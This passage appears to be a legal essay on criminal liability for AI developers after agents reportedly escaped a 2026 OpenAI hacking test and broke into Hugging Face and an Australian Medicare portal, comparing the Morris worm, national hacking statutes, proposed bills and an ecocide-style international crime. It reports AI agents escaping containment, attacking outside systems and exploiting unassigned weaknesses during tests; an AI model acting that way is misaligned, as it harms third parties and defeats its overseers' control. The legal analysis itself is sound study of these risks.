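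Prosecutors could try to get around this problem by relying on the agents' own intent. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, argues that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, which is the kind of intent the Act requires, but concludes that the people who run OpenAI have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. An inventive prosecutor might argue that an AI model is a "person" under the Act, because the Act's definition of that term ends with the words "legal or other entity". Even if that argument succeeded, the model would be the defendant and no executive would go to prison.

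Federal law also punishes people who commit crimes through someone or something else. Under section 2(b) of title 18, a person who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is as guilty as if they had. This would cover an engineer who told an agent to steal the test answers from Hugging Face, but not one who told it to solve the test and tried, however inadequately, to keep it in a sandbox.

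Clause (a)(5)(B) covers recklessly causing damage, but only when the damage results from intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. A student who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and recklessly crashes it is guilty, even without meaning to crash anything, because the student meant to get in. A developer whose agent escapes from a test may be far more reckless than the student, but has not intentionally entered anyone's network. Clause (a)(5)(C) drops the requirement of recklessness about damage but still requires intentional access. Laurie Voss writes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone", though Voss is a software developer rather than a lawyer.

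The Act defines damage as impairment of the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. Copying a file without altering it does not obviously meet that definition. But the definition would probably not protect OpenAI, because the agents also changed Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines.

Only (a)(5)(A) does not require access, but it requires the defendant to have caused damage intentionally. It is also the only clause in the table under which a death can bring a life sentence. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital network and patients died, the executive who had recklessly approved the test could not be guilty under (a)(5)(A) unless they had intended to damage a computer. Manslaughter would be a better charge because it does not require intent to access or damage anything.

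Congress also barred civil suits under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. That bar does not apply to criminal prosecutions, but it suggests that lawmakers did not see the Act as a way to police careless engineering.

### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled on an experiment that got out of control. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate that network security was poor. He meant it to spread without attracting attention. The worm queried each machine for an existing copy and normally did not install another if the machine reported one. Because an administrator could block the worm by programming a machine to report a copy falsely, Morris made it copy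 itself anyway one time in seven.

That ratio was far too high. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities filled with copies of the worm and crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

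On appeal, Morris argued that the prosecution should have had to prove that he intended to cause damage. The court held that the word "intentionally" in the version of the Act then in force applied only to gaining access. Morris met that requirement because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to crash anything.

The decision helps a prosecutor because it shows that an experimenter can be guilty without malice, and that a program can carry out the unauthorised access after its author has lost control of it. But Morris designed the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords, and he released it onto the network himself. He intended the access, even though the worm did more harm than he expected. OpenAI's researchers asked their agents to exploit flaws inside a test environment and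 tried to keep them there, but the agents got out.

The court's account of the Act's history makes the difference harder to overcome. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element in (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish intentional intrusions, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. The committee had in mind people who opened somebody else's files by accident, not companies that tested autonomous hacking systems. But "careless" is close to the strongest accusation a prosecutor could make about Anthropic's misconfigured test, and it may also describe OpenAI's decision to resume testing.

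### Whether prosecutors should bring the case

Cohen and colleagues make the most developed argument for criminal liability. They contend that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards on a highly capable model, told it to exploit software and left it with a restricted route to the internet. In their view, this creates "a plausible theory of recklessness" under (a)(5)(B). Besides Morris, they cite Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a civil case in which a federal court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update allegedly caused unintended damage.

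The lawyers' theory is a weaker match for the clause than for the facts. A jury might well find that running the test was reckless, but (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only when it follows an intentional intrusion. Neither precedent solves this problem, because Porsche meant to send its update to its customers' cars and Morris meant to send his worm to other people's computers. The lawyers' practical advice is sounder. They tell companies to record the risk assessment behind any decision to reduce safeguards, the containment measures they relied on and who approved the decision, because a documented analysis can help rebut an accusation of recklessness.

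The defence can also contest recklessness. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, which does not become a crime because the brakes were removed. Developers routinely reduce safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, and the public benefits if they find out before release. The comparison supports switching off the filters more than it supports the restart on 7 July, because a carmaker whose test vehicle had just broken through the barrier would have to show that the repaired barrier was strong enough before running another test.

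Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the intrusion as a crime at a Senate hearing in late September. He told senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Ohm is right about how serious the conduct was, but his substitution adds intent, the one element the prosecution lacks, because an employee who broke into Hugging Face would have meant to do so.

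Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". But Morris released the worm himself, and he did it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide the fact that it came from Cornell.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the Act as it now stands to bring charges over these hacks. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such statutes are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Bailey may be more cautious than some prosecutors, since he helped write the policies that steered the department away from prosecuting good-faith security researchers, but he has the stronger argument about the Act's wording.

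The Department of Justice's charging policy supports the same conclusion. The department will not charge anyone with access "without authorization", including under (a)(5)(B), unless the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The policy binds the department's prosecutors but is not law, and the department can change it.

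President Trump made AI-assisted hacking a priority for those prosecutors on 2 June, a month before the intrusion, when he signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues, who quote this section, conclude that companies may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but this overstates the order's effect. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue first but cannot remove an element from an offence, and "utilizes" most naturally describes someone who uses AI to hack on purpose.

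By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced charges against OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their employees over these intrusions, but officials had used other powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A public interest law group filed a civil suit in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California filed a separate civil suit in November (YAC News, *California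 says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

### When an intrusion is no longer a surprise

OpenAI's best defence is that nobody expected the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that defence gets weaker each time something similar happens. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to lose control of an agent this way could say it had not known such a thing was possible. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, another one is "at a minimum knowing". OpenAI has called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and a prosecutor in a later case could read that statement to the jury.

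The argument might apply even to the first incident. Researchers from OpenAI and several other institutions had published a paper on ExploitGym in May. Voss points out that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks in the paper's experiments, but 90 of those solutions did not count because the model had exploited a weakness other than the assigned one. When the researchers switched the normal safety filters back on, they blocked every attempt at exploitation. Anyone who read the paper knew that agents would stray from the assigned route and that the filters would stop them. However, straying within a test is very different from breaking into another company, and the paper gave no particular reason to expect Hugging Face to be the target.

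According to *Autonomous Hacking*, an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a user who directs an agent to hack is plainly liable. If the user's instructions are vague, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable. Criminal intent is very hard to prove when an agent does something its operator neither authorised nor anticipated, but the firm says that ignored warnings, disabled controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis.

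The firm also suggests that prosecutors could rely on wilful blindness. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The court expressly distinguished this from recklessness. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June and seem to have misjudged what they found, which isn't deliberate avoidance. A manager who responded to these incidents by switching off the monitoring of future tests would be much more vulnerable to the argument.

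Even if repetition proves knowledge, the Act may require more. Kajunju's argument would have worked better before 1986, when Congress changed "knowingly" in (a)(2) to "intentionally". Suppose a developer learns that about one test run in a thousand ends with an agent inside somebody else's network, and then starts ten thousand runs. At least one intrusion is practically certain. A court might treat such a certain result as intended, as courts sometimes do in other areas of criminal law. But the developer would still be trying to prevent each intrusion, and Congress chose the stricter word to focus on people with a clear intent to enter.

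A second incident would matter much more to a charge that requires only recklessness. An executive who approved another test after the July 2026 intrusion could hardly deny being aware that agents can escape and attack outside systems. If an agent then escaped and killed someone, that awareness would be valuable evidence of manslaughter, provided that the executive also recognised a danger to life.

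### Australia and the United Kingdom

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The date could also matter in the American case, because anyone responsible for the July tests who already knew about the Medicare breach could not claim that an attack on an outside organisation was unimaginable.

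Australia's Criminal Code would make the causal link easier to prove than the mental element. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, which could describe starting the agent. Section 478.1, the basic offence of accessing restricted data, also requires that the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers recklessness about impairing data, but only if the person knew the modification was unauthorised. An operator who did not know the agent had reached the portal would commit neither offence.

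British law has much the same structure. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an article by a London law firm, considers how the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply to similar conduct in the UK. Section 1 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. The firm therefore sees "a potential legislative gap" and asks whether the law should punish people who negligently or recklessly let loose a system that can damage other people's computers.

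The firm's article does not discuss section 3 of the Act, which covers a person who is reckless about whether an unauthorised act will impair a computer or its data, and carries up to ten years in prison. Doing an act includes causing one to be done, so a prosecutor could argue that whoever started the test caused what the agents did. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security, with a maximum sentence of life in the most serious cases. Under both sections, recklessness about the harm is enough only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised. A developer who recklessly releases an agent without knowing that it will attack anyone is therefore not guilty under either section.

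In England, the offence of public nuisance partly fills the gap left by the Computer Misuse Act, because it does not require unauthorised access. A developer who recklessly exposed the public to serious harm, for instance by running a test from which agents could reach hospital networks, might be guilty of it. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which affected a few companies and exposed a small amount of data, probably would not qualify.

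## The view that legislatures should create new offences for AI developers

Supporters of new offences want to make the dangerous decision itself a crime. Manslaughter requires a death, and the hacking statutes require intent or knowledge about the access. Reckless endangerment and similar offences require neither, but they exist in only some places, and the American ones carry light sentences or cover only listed physical dangers.

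One argument for new offences is that existing law can make the severity of a charge depend on luck. Suppose two chief executives each release an agent after reading the same alarming test results. One agent opens the valves at a chemical plant and kills 300 people, while a technician stops the other in time. The executives made the same decision for the same reasons, yet under the Model Penal Code one could face 300 counts of manslaughter and the other a misdemeanour charge. Another argument is that a conviction after a death can warn others who run the same risk, but this would not work if a catastrophe left no survivors.

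However, dropping the requirement of harm makes a case harder to prove. After a disaster, the jury knows that the risk was real. If nothing has happened, the executive can say that the decision was sound, and the prosecution has to rely on experts' predictions. Most drafts therefore replace harm with something else a court can observe, such as a missing licence or a neglected safety measure.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that executives should face consequences if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Tsetis is an entrepreneur who used to run a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. Hiding a problem from a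 regulator would be the easiest to write into a criminal statute, because a court can compare what the company knew with what it reported. Underfunding would be the hardest, because nobody has settled how much funding a safety team needs.

The table compares three American bills, an Italian law that directs the government to create an offence, and a British banking offence that legislators could adapt.

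| Measure | Who can be charged | Conduct | Mental element | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill, 2026) | Any person or entity | Developing or deploying superintelligence, breaking the pause on advanced AI, or attempting either | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years; dissolution for a company |
| GUARD Act (US bill, 2025) | Any person | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that sexually solicits minors or encourages suicide or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $100,000 per offence |
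| S.2938 (US bill, 2025) | Any person | Deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme | None in the penalty clause | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Law 132/2025 (Italy) | Makers, suppliers and professional users of AI | Failing to adopt or update safety measures, if this creates a concrete danger | Intention or negligence | Left to a government decree |
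| Section 36, Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 (UK) | Senior managers of banks | Taking, or failing to prevent, a decision that causes the bank to fail | Awareness of the risk of failure | Up to 7 years |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most severe of these bills on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

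The sponsors base their case on escaped AI agents and developers' broken promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to halt or delay work on models that outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar says that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is fair in criminal law, since a food vendor can commit an offence by trading without a permit, even if nobody falls ill.

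*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrower test, under which a system must beat people in most domains. The difference could decide a case, because frontier models already match people at a broad range of cognitive tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the sponsors' wording covers products now on sale.

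An American court can strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement (Kolender v. Lawson, 1983). In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision for crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because it made judges guess how dangerous an imaginary, typical version of the crime would be. But the Court saw no general problem with asking a jury whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. An offence of recklessly releasing a particular model would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge. The phrase "a broad range of domains" is more open to challenge, because two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies.

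*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* raises a different objection. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, define the banned technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. The article argues that such a rule cannot take effect until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. But a legislature can ban a system because it is capable of causing extinction, before it does so, as Sanders and Casar propose. This capability would be hard to prove, because no laboratory can safely test whether a model is able to disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The article suggests banning some of those directly, such as the ability to replicate without human help or to deceive people systematically.

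The pause has a much clearer boundary. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, as Stan reports from the bill's section-by-section summary. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Engineers can estimate the total before they start training, so developers would have fair notice. But developers could get round a numerical limit by training a model just below it, or by finding methods that need less computation for the same ability.

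A legislature could reduce the conflict between having a clear rule and preventing evasion by using the numerical threshold only to decide who needs permission. A regulator would then examine each system and impose conditions. The crime would be proceeding without approval or defying a written order, so a jury would not have to decide what superintelligence is. The bill's approval system is already a step towards this, and it is a sounder basis for a prison sentence than the definition of superintelligence.

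### Knowledge, attempts and the nuclear comparison

The sponsors' summary does not specify a mental element, but a court would probably not allow someone to be imprisoned for an innocent mistake. In Ruan v. United States (2022), the government prosecuted two doctors for prescribing opioids outside ordinary medical practice, an offence that can carry 20 years or more. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be. By the same reasoning, a developer could be convicted only if it knew the facts that made its system illegal, unless Congress clearly provided otherwise.

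That requirement would reward a company for not testing its models, as R v Rose does in England. Wilful blindness would cover an executive who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not one who never thought of running it. A duty to test, with its own penalty, would cover both cases.

The summary also covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. Attempt usually requires intent, which is hard to prove against most defendants but might be easy to prove here, because several companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence. Meta named a division after it in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. A prosecutor would still have to show that what the company was building met the statutory definition.

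Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but it is much lower. The federal ban on private nuclear weapons, in govinfo's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, applies to anyone who knowingly takes part in developing one. The penalty provision, also on govinfo, sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life. The 20-year figure matches the penalty for a different offence, helping a foreign terrorist power with a weapons programme, which is reproduced in Justia's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*.

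The comparison with nuclear offences is also weak on the mental element, because those offences require knowledge or wilfulness. Federal law defines an atomic weapon partly by its principal purpose, which must be use as a weapon or the development of one. An AI developer normally has a lawful purpose, such as selling a model that writes software, and the danger comes from the model's other capabilities.

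*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* draws a different lesson from nuclear law. It praises precise limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and calls for equally precise limits for AI. Those quantities are useful for deciding when international inspectors should intervene, but they are not elements of the American crime, which depends mainly on what the defendant knew. Someone who built a bomb with 7 kilograms of plutonium would be just as guilty.

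### Whether a ban would punish research

Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people in order to study how to detect deception. The ban could criminalise this research unless the final law exempted it. The risk would be greatest for academics and small laboratories, because they cannot afford much legal advice.

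Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The 10^25 threshold exempts most university research from the pause. But it would not protect someone studying deception in a small model if the ban on precursor characteristics applied to systems of every size.

American law on biological weapons offers a possible model for an exemption. Under section 175(b) of title 18, possessing a dangerous biological agent is a crime if its type or quantity is not reasonably justified by a protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purpose. An AI statute could use similar words, on the condition that the researcher keeps the system contained. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety test, so an exemption for all testing would have protected the decision that supporters of new offences most want to punish.

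Broad laws against catastrophe can also catch trivial conduct. In Bond v. United States (2014), federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention because she spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct, but only after she had spent years in prison. A legislature could reduce the risk of such prosecutions by limiting the offence to conduct that risks catastrophic harm, defined by numerical thresholds like those in California's SB 53.

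A few people who build these systems support the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposes tighter controls. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". All the American bills in the table will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

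### Italy's offence of failing to take safety measures

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, takes a narrower approach. Article 24 directs the government to create one or more offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. Nobody would have to be hurt, but prosecutors would have to show that the danger was real in the particular case.

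The law gave the government twelve months to issue the necessary decrees. Article 24 is an instruction to ministers, so prosecutors cannot charge anyone under it directly. It leaves the decree to set the penalty and, most importantly for developers, the safety measures they must take. If the decree did not specify those measures, the offence would have much the same problem of notice as the American definition of superintelligence. The decree could avoid this by referring to the duties the EU's AI Act already imposes on developers of the most capable models, including testing them and reducing systemic risks.

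Two features of Article 24 suit AI well. The offence can be committed intentionally or negligently, so a developer could not escape liability by never considering the danger. Article 24 also requires the government to make responsibility depend on how much control the defendant actually had over the system. That would help distinguish the head of a laboratory who overruled the safety team from a hospital manager who followed the supplier's instructions.

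The idea has a long history in Italian law. Article 437 of the penal code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to install equipment meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work. The sentence is six months to five years, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows. Prosecutors used the article after a fire at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in 2007. The company had postponed fire protection at the plant because it planned to close it. The courts convicted several managers, including Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary. His final sentence, mainly for manslaughter, was nine years and eight months. The case shows that courts can hold a senior executive responsible for a missing precaution, though it was brought only after people had died.

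### American bills on chatbots and agents

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, deals with chatbots, but its criminal provisions would be easy to adapt to catastrophic AI risks. As introduced, the bill makes it an offence to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. A similar offence covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. A company commits the first offence by offering the dangerous chatbot, whether or not a child has come to harm.

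A legislature could turn the GUARD Act's offence into a workable endangerment offence for frontier developers by replacing the risk to minors with a risk of mass death. It would also need to specify how large the risk must be. Any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of generating a terrible response, and its developer knows this, so the Act's wording could make a careful company guilty along with a reckless one. The Model Penal Code avoids this problem by requiring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The GUARD Act's penalty is also tiny for a large company and includes no prison term.

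Bills aimed at more dangerous systems rely less on criminal law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act the same day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The act would have a federal standards agency publish guidance on deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams reports that the guidance would be voluntary. Ignoring it would not be an offence under the bill, although a prosecutor in a manslaughter case could use it to show what a careful company would have done.

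S.2938, a Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A daily fine suits a company that keeps an unapproved model on the market, but would matter much less once a model's weights had spread across the internet.

### A British offence for reckless bankers

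Section 36 of the UK's Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 is the closest existing model for an offence aimed at the people who make the decision. Parliament passed it after the financial crisis of 2008, when several British banks collapsed and hardly any of their leaders faced criminal charges. A senior manager is guilty if four things are true:

- the manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it;
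- the manager was aware that the decision might cause the bank to fail;
- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
- the decision did cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years. British regulators also require banks to record what each senior manager is responsible for, which makes it harder for managers to blame a committee. A frontier developer could keep the same kind of record, naming one person responsible for containment during tests and another for the decision to release a model.

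The offence came into force in March 2016, and there is no known prosecution under it. One reason is that few British banks have failed since then. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary had to be rescued in 2023, but the trouble had started with its American parent. The offence does not apply to decisions taken before it came into force, so it could not be used against the bankers whose conduct inspired it. A new AI offence would not apply to earlier decisions either, so nobody could be tried under it for the Hugging Face intrusion.

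If Parliament copied section 36 directly, the new offence would not meet the main demand of those who want one, because under section 36 a manager commits no crime until the bank fails. An AI version that required a catastrophe would add little to manslaughter, except where the damage was purely financial. Parliament could instead require only that the decision created a serious risk of catastrophic harm. A defendant's awareness of the risk would often be easy to prove, since many leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. The trial would then mostly be about whether the conduct fell far below a reasonable standard, and the law would need to give the jury some way to measure that.

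### Liability without a guilty mind

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes furthest in removing the mental element. Krook imagines an AI agent that turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal for its user, hiring people through a gig-work platform to do the physical jobs. The workers may think they are running ordinary errands, the user did not ask for a crime, and the developer did not predict one. Krook concludes that nobody may have the necessary intent, and proposes several reforms, including strict-liability offences for developers who cause public harm or systemic risk. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove any mental element about the harm.

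Strict liability would solve the problem of proof, but it would also punish people who may have had no way to foresee what happened. It is hardest to justify in the situation Krook describes, where the agent's behaviour surprised everyone. If the developer had been warned, recklessness would already be enough for a conviction under a well-drafted endangerment offence.

"Systemic risk" also needs a tighter definition before it could form part of a crime. The AI Act presumes that any model above its computing threshold poses such a risk, so a strict liability offence of creating systemic risk could apply to every frontier developer, however careful. The offence would have to be failing to control the risk.

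*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* also calls strict liability essential, and cites American export controls, under which supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. This is true of the civil penalties, but prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful to send an exporter to prison, for which the maximum term is 20 years. The example therefore supports fining a developer without proof of fault more than it supports imprisoning its chief executive.

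Canadian law allows a middle course. In R v Sault Ste Marie (1978), a pollution case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a defendant charged with a regulatory offence can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. The court ruled in 1985 that a legislature may not make an offence punishable by imprisonment if it allows no such defence.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 similarly requires no injury. Employers must protect outsiders from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. When the Science Museum in London let a cooling tower become a possible source of legionnaires' disease, the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that the risk to passers-by was enough for a conviction, without proof that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. A director who consented to or connived in a company's offence, or whose neglect led to it, is also guilty and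 can go to prison for up to two years.

In R v Chargot (2008), a farm worker was killed when a dumper truck overturned. The House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to identify exactly what the employer had done wrong. Once the prosecution proved that the employer had exposed the worker to a risk, the employer had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show why its containment was good enough, so prosecutors would not have to find the flaw in a system that the developer understands far better than they do.

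## The view that it should be an international crime, on the model of ecocide

A new national offence works only if the government of the developer's country passes it and prosecutors there enforce it. Otherwise, people in other countries can do little, even though a model released in California can kill people in Kenya. An international crime would set a common rule and could allow a court outside the developer's country to enforce it. The most fully drafted example is ecocide, which Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa want to add to the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). The proposed text was written with polluters in mind, but it would punish people for knowingly running the risk of a disaster, which is also what critics accuse AI executives of doing.

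### Why the campaign targets individuals

International law already holds states responsible for environmental damage. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries, advised that states have binding duties to protect the climate. *Paper on Ecocide* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for the association of lawyers who practise at the International Criminal Court, explains that a state that breaches those duties may have to stop, promise not to do it again and make full reparation. But taxpayers fund the reparation, often long after the minister or executive who made the decision has left.

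Making companies pay has a similar weakness. Suslu (2025) argues in *Filling the Gap* that large extractive companies treat lawsuits and settlements as routine operating costs. A chief executive can pass those costs on to shareholders or customers, but would have to serve a prison sentence personally. Relying on this difference, the campaign group Stop Ecocide International predicts on its *About* page that decision-makers who face criminal liability will have dangers researched better and adopt proper safety protocols. The same argument applies to frontier AI developers, for whom the $1 million maximum penalty in California's SB 53 is trivial.

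The focus on individuals also follows a tradition that began after the Second World War, when the tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg held that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The ICC can try only human beings, so a prosecutor there could charge a company's officers but not the company.

Existing international crimes rarely apply to those officers. The Rome Statute covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and in December 2025 the ICC's prosecutors published a policy on charging these crimes when they involve environmental damage. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the head of Stop Ecocide International welcomed the policy but pointed out that it could not be used against reckless harm in peacetime. The same gap exists for AI.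 The ICC could already charge a general who used an AI system to exterminate civilians, but almost certainly not an executive who recklessly released a system that killed as many people.

### The campaign and the votes it needs

The American botanist Arthur Galston coined the word "ecocide" around 1970 to condemn the US military's use of herbicides in Vietnam. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, used it in June 1972 at the UN environment conference in Stockholm to denounce the destruction caused by bombing, bulldozers and herbicides. Treaties later in the 1970s restricted environmental damage in war. In the 1990s the UN's International Law Commission considered a crime of wilful and severe damage to the environment, but dropped it. The Rome Statute of 1998 covers such damage only as a war crime in conflicts between states, and the ICC has never charged anyone with it.

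The Scottish barrister Polly Higgins revived the idea of a peacetime crime of ecocide in 2010. Ten years later, the Stop Ecocide Foundation convened an international panel of lawyers, led by the Senegalese prosecutor Dior Fall Sow and the British barrister Philippe Sands, to write a definition, which was published in June 2021. On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed amending the Rome Statute to include the crime.

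Amendments go to the Assembly of States Parties, in which every member of the ICC has a vote. A majority of those voting must first agree to take up the proposal. If members cannot then reach consensus, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. The ICC has a little over 120 members, so the sponsors would need more than 80 votes. Even after adoption, the new crime would apply only in relation to states that ratified it. Ratification is slow. ICC members agreed in 2010 on amendments that would allow the Court to try the crime of aggression, but only 46 members had ratified them by November 2024.

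Support for ecocide is growing but is still far short of 80 votes. Weiss and colleagues list the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, the Republic of the Congo and Burundi as countries that declared support in the year after the proposal, although Burundi left the ICC in 2017 and so has no vote. At a world conservation congress in October 2025, 46 states voted on a resolution endorsing the proposed crime. More voted in favour than abstained, and only a handful, including Saudi Arabia and Norway, voted against. The vote had no legal effect on the Rome Statute.

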